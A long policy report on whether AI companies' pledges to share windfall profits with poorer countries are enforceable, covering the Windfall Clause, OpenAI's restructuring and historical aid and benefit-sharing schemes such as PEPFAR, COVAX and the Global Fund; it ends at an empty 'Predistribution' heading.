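The high threshold helps make the contract lawful. Directors of American companies can give to charity only if the gift serves the company and is reasonable in size. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors sign. They imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, which would then owe $488 billion a year. After discounting for the delay and the low odds, they put the cost of signing at about $650 million in 2010 dollars, compared with the roughly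 $414 million given by the largest corporate cash donor of 2015.

The cost of signing a windfall clause rises as the profits it covers become more likely. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less willing to sign. No frontier developer has publicly signed one, although OpenAI helped to fund their report.

A firm that did sign might look for ways to avoid paying. It could book the profits in a subsidiary, so the contract would have to cover the whole corporate group. It could try to pay shareholders first, but American law lets companies pay dividends only from what is left after their debts. It could also sell its AI to a firm that hadn't signed, though the sale price would itself count as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues expect other loopholes to remain. For example, the leading engineers could leave and start a company that hadn't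 signed.

The report doesn't specify who would distribute the money, but argues that the distributor should spend it effectively, answer for its decisions, have political legitimacy and be acceptable to the firms. Possible safeguards include electing some of the decision-makers, giving international organisations a role, and letting some or all individuals challenge the fund's management in court.

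The choice of distributor also affects whether anyone would enforce the contract, because the distributor is the party that could sue for the money. If the firm controlled the distributor, as Anthropic controls its Public Benefit Fund, the distributor would be very unlikely to sue.

### Would competing firms sign?

A firm might refuse to sign a windfall clause for fear that its rivals would keep all their profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models this problem as a simple mathematical game and reaches a surprisingly hopeful conclusion.

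In the game, several firms race to build a transformative AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and less to the losers, depending on their "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.5.

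When the firms know one another's capabilities, the leader's best level of safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

Now suppose that both firms have pledged half the prize to good causes and regard a donation as only 20% as bad as a disaster. Losing is less painful, because half the prize will go to causes the loser mostly likes. Effective enmity falls to about 0.28, and the leader raises its safety to 0.72, which cuts the chance of disaster to 28%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, even though it has promised to give away half its winnings, because it is now much more likely to avoid disaster and keep the rest. The other firm's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.47.

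The promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can leave the giving to its rivals. In Bova and colleagues' main example, two firms both gain by pledging the entire prize as long as they consider donations at most about 40% as bad as a disaster. Firms are keener to sign when the race is more dangerous, for instance because there are more competitors. They also rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead, although the leader may want to negotiate a smaller payment.

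Bova and colleagues conclude that the Windfall Clause is "highly credible", but they tested only whether firms would abandon the clause during the race and assumed that the winner would pay afterwards. Once a firm has won safely, it no longer needs to avert a disaster, so a selfish winner would rather keep the money. They acknowledge that the winner might even be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Their game also has only one winner and excludes governments as competitors.

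The people who are supposed to benefit have no part in the agreement. Firms are most willing to sign when they like the causes they will fund, so they have a reason to choose those causes themselves. Letting the recipients run the body that distributes the funds might be fairer, but firms might be less willing to accept it.

### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap?

OpenAI made a promise much like the Windfall Clause in 2019 and withdrew it in 2025. When it created a for-profit arm to raise money, it limited how much investors and employees could earn. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and everything above the caps would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. It also wrote, "we may update our implementation as the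 world changes."

OpenAI did not publish the total of the caps, but one of its representatives testified that it was "north of $250 billion", according to a January 2026 court order in *Musk v. Altman*, reproduced by FindLaw. Investors had to receive that much before the nonprofit got any of the excess.

The caps were also growing. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion on $2 billion in 2021, and $60 billion on $10 billion in 2023. The last cap was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025, and would have reached about $370 billion after ten increases. Even without the restructuring, the nonprofit might have had to wait a very long time for its share.

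In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would replace the caps with ordinary shares. In a letter to employees (OpenAI, 2025), Altman wrote that the old structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI but no longer did in "a world of many great AGI companies".

This argument has some merit because a company with strong competitors is less likely to make enough profit to exceed a cap. But investors evidently thought the caps might cost them money. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, made half of a $40 billion investment conditional on the restructuring and the removal of the caps, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company, worth around $135 billion at the time. Microsoft's three caps had totaled $92 billion before the annual increases began.

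The nonprofit got its 26% stake and the warrant for more shares. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays its owners. If the old caps had stayed at exactly $250 billion, and leaving out the warrant and the nonprofit's small earlier stake, the nonprofit would receive the same amount under either system at a total payout of about $340 billion. If OpenAI paid out $300 billion, the nonprofit would get $78 billion, compared with $50 billion under the old system. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, it would get $260 billion instead of $750 billion.

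The Foundation therefore gave up much of the benefit of an enormous success, the case for which OpenAI had made its original promise, in return for more money from an ordinary one. It can also sell or borrow against its shares now, which is useful to a charity that wants to save lives this decade.

### What did the attorneys general obtain?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge OpenAI's restructuring because its nonprofit is headquartered in California and registered in Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and it identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings thus represented about 8 billion people, but only voters in Delaware, which has about a million residents, could elect or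 dismiss her.

Both offices agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted several conditions. The nonprofit keeps its power over the company's board, and the company has the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security, the directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. The company must also give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other services it reasonably needs, free of charge.

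The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds some ways to check compliance. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to moving either headquarters out of California. This notice would give the state time to go to court.

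These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to drop its mission quietly, but they do not restore the profit cap, require the Foundation to spend a minimum amount or reserve anything for poorer countries. The memorandum notes that the nonprofit's assets in California "benefit the People of California" and mentions jobs and tax revenue there. Those are natural concerns for a state official, but it is unclear who, if anyone, negotiated on behalf of people in countries such as Kenya.

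The nonprofit's control also has a limit that its description of that control omits. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders, too, can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could use this power against directors they considered too generous, although the Foundation's 26% stake would make such a vote difficult to win.

### Could someone in Nairobi or Dhaka sue?

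If the OpenAI Foundation neglected its mission, almost nobody in Kenya or Bangladesh could take it to court. Under California's Corporations Code section 5142, people can't sue over a breach of charitable trust just because OpenAI has promised to benefit them. Those who can sue include the charity itself, its officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and the attorney general.

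Someone with a "special interest" in a charity can also have standing, the legal right to bring a case. California's Supreme Court accepted this in 1964, partly because the attorney general could not realistically police every charity alone. But the court also wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public, which would include a nurse in Nairobi. She could ask California's attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf. A clinic in Dhaka with a signed grant agreement could probably sue for its own grant, but not for one the Foundation had never awarded.

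Musk, who has far more money than any clinic, tested these rules in 2025 by asking California's attorney general to sue OpenAI on behalf of the state for abandoning its charitable purpose. The office refused, saying his request did not serve the public interest of Californians (MLex, *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI*, 2025).

Musk also sued in his own name. He had given OpenAI about $38 million, and the judge ruled that a donor could try to enforce the conditions of a gift even if the money had passed through intermediaries. But he could not seek remedies on behalf of the nonprofit, as OpenAI (2026) pointed out in a court filing. In May 2026, a jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken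 its promise. Musk was not an ideal representative of humanity, because he runs a competing AI company. Still, if a donor with his resources could not get a verdict on whether OpenAI broke its promise, a Bangladeshi charity would have little chance of getting one.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so only its stockholders can sue over its duty to balance profit against its public purpose. To sue a listed public benefit corporation under Delaware law, stockholders must hold at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A Kenyan pension fund could afford that stake, unlike a Kenyan data labeller. Even a successful lawsuit would concern how the directors had weighed different interests, and would not entitle anyone in Kenya to a payment.

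Local courts can enforce local law, as Kenya's High Court did when it ordered World to delete people's biometric data. They can stop a company from doing something in their country, but would struggle to make a San Francisco foundation spend money there.

### Reasons to expect the developers to pay

Enforcement matters less once a donor has handed over the assets. The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, so the company doesn't have to decide again in 2035 whether to give them. Anthropic's transfer to its own fund provides weaker protection, but it did require the company to act before its profits arrived.

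Some personal pledges are binding too. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the Founders Pledge commits technology entrepreneurs to donate part of what they earn when they sell their companies, whereas the better-known Giving Pledge is only a statement of intent. Donors who move shares into a donor-advised fund also give up legal ownership. Any Anthropic employees who have done this can still recommend charities, but they can't take the shares back.

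Public pressure has changed one developer's plans. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. Former employees, labour groups and charities objected, according to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI dropped that part of the plan after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

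The nonprofit's expected stake also grew, from a reported $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, to $130 billion, or 26%. Part of the increase came from OpenAI's rising value, but at the final valuation of $500 billion, the larger percentage was worth an extra $35 billion to $85 billion. Pressure from critics and officials was probably one cause of the increase.

Employees have some leverage because AI researchers are scarce and many have strong views about how companies use the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. That seems too large to be the effect of reputation alone. But if it were, a company with a $10 billion annual wage bill would have to pay about $6 billion more a year after losing that reputation. That would give it a strong reason to keep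 a promise costing $5 billion a year, but not one costing $100 billion. Many employees also own shares, so they could gain financially if the company broke its promise.

These pressures make it fairly likely that the developers will give away large sums. They are weaker evidence that much of the money will go abroad, because most of the groups that pressed OpenAI were American, as are most of the officials and employees who could press it again.

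### What would make the promises more credible?

Four changes would give people abroad firmer assurances:

- A developer could transfer its shares irrevocably to a legally separate body. The trustees would remain free to move money from malaria to job losses as needs changed, but nobody could return it to the company.
- It could publish rules that outsiders can check, such as a minimum annual payout with a set share for low-income countries. A journalist in Lilongwe could then work out from the annual accounts whether the fund had followed them. The rules should also say who can change them and how much notice they must give.
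- It could appoint independent trustees whom the company can't dismiss, and give them the right and the budget to sue it. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't meet this standard, because its board overlaps so heavily with the company's.
- It could name some beneficiaries and give them enforceable rights. A contract might promise $50 million a year to clinics in Malawi and let an association of those clinics sue if the money didn't arrive. Naming one association would avoid the flood of lawsuits that worried California's Supreme Court, and the contract could provide for arbitration in Malawi, so that the clinics wouldn't need to hire lawyers in San Francisco.

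## What happened to earlier promises to share with the whole world?

Governments have promised to share money, medicines and technology with poorer countries for more than fifty years. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that such efforts have had mixed results and have rarely reduced imbalances of power. Control by people in rich countries can't fully explain the failures, because officials in Washington ran one of the most successful programmes. A fund run from San Francisco would therefore not necessarily have the same trouble.

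### Aid and climate finance

In 1970, the UN General Assembly set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid by the middle of the decade. These countries agreed only to make their best efforts. Each government kept control of its own aid budget, recipients had no vote on it, and the United States never accepted the target.

Fifty-five years later, the main donors gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the official count of aid. Meeting the target would have taken about $470 billion, so that year's shortfall was roughly four times the value of Anthropic's fund. Donors spent $23 billion of the $174.3 billion on hosting refugees at home, nearly as much as the $24.5 billion they sent directly to sub-Saharan Africa.

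Britain wrote the target into law in 2015, but that didn't protect it. The law only requires ministers to explain a shortfall to Parliament, and nobody can enforce it in court. The government cut aid to 0.5% of national income in 2021 and plans to cut it further, to 0.3%, in 2027.

Donor control doesn't explain everything, though. Norway and the United States have equal control over their aid budgets, but in 2025 Norway gave 1.03% of its income and the United States gave about 0.1%. Denmark, Luxembourg and Sweden also exceeded the target.

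The promise on climate finance had a clearer amount and date. In 2009, rich countries agreed to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. They didn't divide the total among themselves, so each could blame the others for a shortfall. They missed the goal in 2020 and 2021 and reached $115.9 billion in 2022, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). In 2024 the total was $136.7 billion.

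Much of that money had not been paid. In *The Climate Finance Files*, written for the anti-poverty campaign ONE, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026) matched donors' promises with payment records. They excluded $35.1 billion of export credits and private investment, which have no payment records, leaving $101.6 billion of public money. They could trace only $60.4 billion of this to a payment. Another $13 to $16 billion will probably still be paid, because donors pay for most projects years after promising the money. But $11.9 billion doesn't appear in the donors' own project records.

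One high-speed railway in India received more climate finance than all the off-grid solar and mini-grid projects in developing countries combined. Eight countries with half of the world's extremely poor people received a quarter of the payments, and the seven other than India received 11% in total.

Sehr Raheja of the Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi research group, told Down To Earth that the two-year delay undermined trust and that the heavy use of loans made matters worse (*Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*). Governments have since adopted a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that new public pledges fell by more than 70% in 2026.

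### COVAX

COVAX was a scheme to share Covid-19 vaccines fairly among countries. The World Health Organization (WHO), UNICEF and two vaccine bodies, Gavi and CEPI, led it. According to Itad's *Evaluating the effectiveness of Covid-19 vaccine delivery by the COVAX initiative*, it aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered almost 1 billion.

Poorer countries did better than this suggests. The 92 countries eligible for donor-funded doses received 833 million of them, against a target of 950 million. But most arrived late in the year, when many rich countries were already offering boosters. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that about 157,000 more people would have survived if COVAX had met its goal of vaccinating 20% of people in each of these countries by the end of 2021.

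COVAX eventually delivered nearly 2 billion doses before it closed in December 2023, by which time two-dose coverage in lower-income countries had reached 57%, compared with 67% worldwide, according to Gavi (2023). Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that its vaccines prevented 2.7 million deaths in these countries by the end of 2022 (Health Policy Watch's *COVAX vaccines helped avert 2.7 million COVID deaths*). This modelled estimate depends on assumptions about how the virus would have spread without the vaccines.

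Recipient governments held 5 of the 28 seats on Gavi's board, but they had little influence over COVAX's original design. The independent evaluation that Gavi commissioned found that a small group had designed the scheme "without meaningful engagement of countries/civil society" to move quickly. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that some officials would criticise COVAX only anonymously, for fear of harming their relationship with it (*How Covax failed on its promise to vaccinate the world*, 2021).

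But more votes for recipients probably wouldn't have prevented the shortage. The evaluators blamed it mainly on rich countries that bought doses early and aggressively, on India's halt to vaccine exports, and possibly on manufacturers that put COVAX's orders behind others. The African Union ran its own purchasing scheme and also had to wait. It ordered 220 million doses in March 2021, but regular deliveries didn't begin until August.

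Recipient countries might have helped more with getting vaccines from the airport to patients. Their health ministers could have told COVAX's designers in 2020 that clinics would need refrigerators and nurses. Gavi approved $775 million for delivery in June 2021, but only a small amount had reached countries by the end of the year.

### Paying countries for plants and viruses

The Nagoya Protocol, a treaty in force since 2014, lets poorer countries bargain over access to their plants, animals and microbes. A government can require foreign researchers to get its consent before using them, and to share what they earn from them. The treaty's results therefore help show whether local control is enough to secure benefits.

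Governments have reported receiving only about $54 million from it in total, according to Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026), of the law firm Covington. That is less than the OpenAI Foundation's single grant to PRISMA, the study of mothers and babies that will store specimens in the United States. India received $35.1 million of the $54 million, and five countries together received 92%. Only 22 of the 65 countries with benefit-sharing laws reported receiving any money. These figures leave out training and joint research, which may be worth more to some countries than the cash.

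A company can often avoid paying by getting the same organism from another country or downloading its genetic sequence from a public database. India has done better, partly because it built a large system of permits. Its national authority collected 2.16 billion rupees and passed on 1.4 billion (65%) to people with a claim to it, according to Down To Earth's *Centre releases insights from first national report on Nagoya Protocol*. But the public has no central place to look up who received how much.

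WHO's influenza framework is a narrower deal but has raised more money. The push for it began in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. WHO's members agreed on the framework in 2011. Companies that use WHO's network of flu laboratories pay an annual contribution, and manufacturers sign contracts to supply vaccines, drugs or tests in the next flu pandemic.

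The framework has collected $350 million from industry in 15 years, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. That is about $23 million a year, nearly four times the Nagoya Protocol's reported average. The contracts also reserve roughly 11% of future pandemic flu vaccine production. This would be a small share for the countries where most of the world's people live, but they would get it as the vaccine was produced, not after rich countries had finished buying. No flu pandemic has occurred since 2011, so it is not yet clear whether manufacturers would honour the contracts if their own governments demanded the same doses.

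Governments are now trying to agree on a similar bargain for other dangerous pathogens. In May 2025, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, under which participating manufacturers would make 20% of their output available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it free. But they left the detailed rules on sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex, and the agreement will open for signature only after countries adopt it, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Countries missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026. They met again in November without reaching a deal and now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

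One dispute is over when companies would become bound by contract. More than 80 countries, many of them African, submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. Under the alternative, which Buder (2026) describes in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, the annex would set only minimum requirements and WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer later. The African countries also want pathogen samples and data to stay in the countries or regions they come from. Manufacturers would get access by agreeing to terms there and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Speaking for the African countries in November, Algeria's delegate rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

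Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks controlling access to samples gives poorer countries little leverage, because a company can usually get the pathogen elsewhere. Tracing which sample led to which product may also be impractical, and restrictions could slow research during an emergency. Love would instead impose the obligation to share benefits when a company asks a government for permission to sell its vaccine. Pakistan's delegate answered part of this in November, arguing that finding a genetic sequence somewhere is different from getting it quickly, lawfully and traceably, and that countries will share faster if they can see what they will get in return.

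Love's plan would work best for countries with large markets. A company would be reluctant to risk losing permission to sell in Germany, but might not even apply for it in Malawi. Poorer countries would therefore need richer ones to impose the condition on their behalf.

### PEPFAR

In January 2003, President George W. Bush announced PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief. Only about 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were then getting HIV drugs. Bush promised $15 billion over five years and treatment for 2 million people. Officials in Washington designed the programme, Congress paid for it, and recipient countries had no vote. By September 2008, PEPFAR was supporting treatment for about 2 million people, as promised.

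*HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (Bendavid and colleagues, 2012) used surveys covering more than 1.5 million adults in 27 countries to compare adult deaths in the nine where PEPFAR concentrated its money with those in the other 18. Once the programme was running, an adult's odds of dying were 16% lower in the nine countries, after adjusting for other differences. This implied that PEPFAR had prevented about 740,000 deaths there between 2004 and 2008. Countries weren't assigned to the programme at random, so something else may explain part of the gap. But the comparison countries also received some money for HIV treatment, which would make PEPFAR's effect look smaller than it was.

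The US government credits PEPFAR with saving about 25 million lives in its first two decades. That estimate comes from a model and depends on assumptions about what other donors and African governments would have done without PEPFAR. Even if the estimate were several times too high, PEPFAR would be one of the most successful aid programmes in history.

Control from Washington did lead to some costly mistakes. Congress at first required a third of the money for HIV prevention to go to programmes promoting abstinence until marriage. Lo, Lowe and Bendavid (2016) studied surveys of nearly 500,000 people in 22 African countries and found no sign that the $1.4 billion spent on this had changed their sexual behaviour. PEPFAR also bought mostly expensive brand-name drugs at first, because it required approval from the American drug regulator. But generic drugs rose from 15% of the packs it bought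 in 2005 to 89% in 2008, saving an estimated $323 million (Holmes and colleagues, 2010).

In January 2025, President Donald Trump paused foreign aid, and officials ordered PEPFAR-funded organisations to stop work, even though Congress had already approved the money. A waiver allowed much of the treatment to resume within weeks, but many testing and prevention services did not recover. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, reported late that year that the number of people taking preventive HIV drugs had fallen by 64% in Burundi and 21% in Vietnam. In South Africa, the number of tests checking whether treatment was working fell by up to 21% in some groups of patients within about two months, according to laboratory data obtained by Reuters.

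These figures measure services. Deaths take longer to appear because people who stop treatment usually survive for months or years. In 2025, UNAIDS projected about 4 million additional deaths by 2029 if the American-funded services collapsed permanently. Much of the treatment has continued, so the actual number should be lower.

The cuts are continuing. Aid for reproductive health, which includes HIV programmes, could be 54% lower in 2026 than in 2024, according to the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026). The OECD also expects the health aid that donor governments give directly to Malawi to halve over the same two years. About 60% of Malawi's health spending comes from abroad.

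This doesn't mean Malawians would have been better off without PEPFAR. A woman who started treatment in 2005 and lost it in 2025 would still have gained twenty years, perhaps enough to raise her children. But her clinic had come to depend on a decision that neither she nor her government had any part in making.

That dependence also weakens a government's position in later negotiations, a danger that Dennis and colleagues list among the main objections to benefit sharing. In December 2025, Kenya signed a health agreement under which the United States would provide up to $1.6 billion over five years. The agreement included terms on sharing patients' data, and a country that needs HIV drugs next month would find it hard to refuse such terms. Kenya's High Court suspended them within days of the signing.

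### The Global Fund and the Green Climate Fund

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began work in 2002, a year before Bush announced PEPFAR, and pays for much of the same treatment. Donors and private organisations hold ten of the twenty votes on its board. Developing countries hold seven, and charities and people affected by the diseases hold three. A decision needs two thirds of the votes in each group of ten, so recipients can block a plan they dislike. In each country, a committee of officials, charities and patients writes the application for money.

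Sharing control did not make the Global Fund noticeably slower than PEPFAR. It approved its first grants within about three months of its first board meeting, and by the end of 2008 it, like PEPFAR, was supporting treatment for about 2 million people, many of them counted by both programs. Unlike PEPFAR, it let countries buy cheap generic drugs from the start. Reviews commissioned by the Global Fund have credited it with large gains against the three diseases but also found its application process burdensome for health ministries.

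The Global Fund estimates that the programmes it supports have saved 70 million lives. It counts everyone saved by a national programme, including people whose treatment PEPFAR or their own government partly paid for. Adding its total to PEPFAR's would therefore count many people twice.

The recipients could not use their votes to make donors pay. In 2011, the Global Fund cancelled a round of grants because it was short of money. It cut existing grants by $1.43 billion in 2025, and that November it raised $11.3 billion towards a target of $18 billion. The United States had been paying about a third of the Fund's budget. But voting did give recipients some influence over where the Fund made cuts, which PEPFAR's patients never had.

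The Green Climate Fund splits power even more equally, with twelve board seats for developed countries and twelve for developing ones, but it has been much slower. Governments created it in 2010, and it approved its first projects in November 2015. At a meeting in July 2018, the board argued for days over procedure and approved none of the eleven projects before it, which were worth nearly $1 billion. The executive director resigned, and the board approved projects worth a similar amount three months later. It has since allowed decisions by a four-fifths majority when it can't reach consensus.

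The fund's review of a project could still take about two years, though management has been trying to cut that to nine months. Despite the seats on the board, international organisations such as the World Bank and UN agencies manage roughly four fifths of the money, largely because smaller national institutions struggle to meet the fund's financial and reporting standards. Most of the fund's projects are too recent to judge how well they have worked.

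In 2025, the United States cancelled $4 billion that it had pledged to the Green Climate Fund but not paid, and in January 2026 it withdrew from the fund. Developing countries kept their twelve seats on the fund's board, but the board had less money to allocate.

### Does control predict delivery?

| Case | Binding force | Recipients' votes | Source of money | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% aid target (1970) | Best efforts | None | Donors' annual budgets | 0.26% in 2025; four donors above target |
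| $100 billion in climate finance (2009) | Political promise | None over donors' budgets | Public budgets, development banks, private investors | Two years late; $60.4 billion traced as paid in 2024 |
| COVAX (2020) | Supply contracts; voluntary donations | 5 of 28 seats on Gavi's board | Donors | About half the 2021 target; nearly 2 billion doses in the end |
| Nagoya Protocol (2014) | Treaty and national laws | Each country controls access | Users of genetic resources | About $54 million reported |
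| WHO influenza framework (2011) | Contracts with companies | All WHO members vote | Industry | $350 million; vaccine supply untested |
| Pandemic Agreement annex | None yet | All WHO members negotiate | Mainly manufacturers | Nothing yet |
| PEPFAR (2003) | US law and annual budgets | None | US government | Met its first treatment target; millions of lives saved; cuts from 2025 |
| Global Fund (2002) | Grant agreements; voluntary donations | 10 of 20, including charities and communities | Mainly governments | Millions of lives saved; cuts from 2025 |
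| Green Climate Fund (2010) | Project agreements; voluntary donations | 12 of 24 | Governments | Slow; few measured results |

A program can succeed under a rich country's control, and sharing control does not guarantee success. PEPFAR and the Global Fund both delivered quickly, although they were governed very differently. The Nagoya Protocol gave countries control over genetic resources that companies could usually get elsewhere, and most of those countries earned little or nothing from it.

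Promises seem more likely to be kept when somebody has set money aside for a specific purpose. HIV programmes could buy pills that worked and count the people taking them. The price of the pills had fallen from over $10,000 a year per patient to a few hundred dollars. Progress on a goal such as adapting to climate change is much harder to buy or count.

Control matters more for what happens later. When American policy changed, PEPFAR's patients had no formal say, while the Global Fund's recipients could at least argue over the cuts. Local influence may also improve decisions about what to fund. The early use of generic drugs suggests this, though PEPFAR soon chose generics without that influence.

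Nine cases are far too few to establish any of this firmly, and they are not independent, since the same American election reduced funding for several of them at once. The best comparison is between PEPFAR and the Global Fund, which tackled the same disease in the same years, but the United States was the largest donor to both and they often worked in the same clinics. The Global Fund may have done well partly because PEPFAR was there, or the other way round. These are also well-known cases, and including smaller schemes that failed or succeeded unnoticed might change these conclusions.

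### How an AI company's promise differs

Governments usually pay for aid out of each year's budget, so a new president can stop it within days. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund already hold their shares, and these can't be cancelled after an election, so their pledges could be more durable than PEPFAR.

Share prices can fall much faster than a large country's tax revenue. Suppose a fund holds $100 billion in shares and has promised to spend $4 billion a year. If the share price falls by 70%, the same spending would take 13% of the fund's remaining value each year. The fund would have to break its promises or sell a lot of shares at low prices. A government with a similar shortfall could borrow or raise taxes.

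A single company also can't use other donors to avoid responsibility, as governments did over climate finance. If Anthropic's fund pays nothing, everyone will know that Anthropic is responsible. But it is harder to know how much a company has given than how much a government has. The OECD collects aid figures from donor governments under common rules, which let outsiders discover the gap between climate promises and payments. No comparable body collects figures from AI companies, which can publish a single total that combines cash with credits for their own products.

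AI is also easier to share than vaccines in one important way, because millions of people can use copies of the same model, while each dose a rich country bought in early 2021 was one that Malawi couldn't have. But running a model takes computing power, and if chips are scarce, the customers who pay most will probably get access first, as they did with vaccines.

Countries that supply data to AI developers have less to withhold than Indonesia had in 2007. Developers have already copied most of the public text in Swahili, and Kenya can't take it back. Kenya could still withhold new recordings and medical data, which have yet to be collected. It can also set conditions on the sale of AI products to its hospitals and ministries, much as Love suggests for vaccines, though a company might give up so small a market rather than meet them.

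## Which other designs would give recipients a say?

A Malawian who dislikes how a fund in San Francisco spends its money can do little except refuse it. Researchers, campaigners and governments have proposed alternatives that would either let her decide how to spend her own share or give her country more control over the technology.

### A global dividend

In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, proposes a "global dividend" of regular payments to every person from the wealth that AI creates. Yelizarova believes people are owed these payments because developers build AI on public data and centuries of shared knowledge.

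The fund could collect money in several ways. Developers could sign contracts to share very large profits, though Yelizarova thinks the original Windfall Clause would be too easy to evade. The fund could instead hold shares in developers, chipmakers and cloud companies. Shares would give it a firmer legal claim, but someone has to pick the right companies and obtain the shares early. Developers could require any large customer that replaces much of its workforce with AI to pay into the fund. Governments could tax AI profits and send part of the revenue abroad. Every option needs the people who would pay to cooperate, and Yelizarova suggests that this may take a crisis.

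An institution like a national wealth fund would invest the money for everyone. It would pay the poorest communities first and add others as it grew. Paying $1 a day to each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty would cost about $255 billion a year, roughly what a firm with profits equal to 2% of world output would owe under the Windfall Clause. No company earns profits anywhere near that large. But a 4% annual payout from Anthropic's existing fund could give $1 a day to about 8 million people, more than a third of Malawi's population.

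The best evidence on such payments comes from a trial that GiveDirectly began in rural Kenya in 2018. In *Universal Basic Income* (2023), Banerjee and colleagues compared 195 villages that got cash with 100 that did not. GiveDirectly promised adults in 44 of the 195 villages about 75 cents a day for 12 years. It promised adults in 80 others the same amount for two years, and paid each adult in the remaining 71 about $500 up front.

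After roughly two years, people in all three groups had received similar totals. But those with the 12-year promise had started more businesses than those whose payments were ending, apparently because they felt safe enough to save and invest. A promise that people believe can therefore help them before most of the money arrives. The $500 payments also led people to start businesses. Recipients did not work less overall, though some left paid jobs to work for themselves.

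An American study by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman has helped to fund, had less encouraging results. Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The larger payments reduced the share of people in work by two percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower than the comparison group's. Their stress fell at first, but the improvement faded. The Kenyan results are probably a better guide to a dividend's early years, when the recipients would be very poor and short of money to invest. The American results may be more relevant if the dividend later reached richer countries.

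Cash lets families choose what to buy but doesn't give them a say over the fund. Alaska pays its residents $1,000 to $2,000 in a typical year from oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's Supreme Court later upheld the cut. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American tribe, pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects the payments. Alaskans and members of the tribe can at least vote for the governments that set the rules. Yelizarova doesn't name a body to run the global version, so it is unclear whom a recipient in Malawi could vote out if her payments stopped.

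Recipients also can't use a dividend to buy things that nobody sells. A family with an extra $30 a month, for example, could pay school fees but could not commission a vaccine or a power line.

### Predistribution

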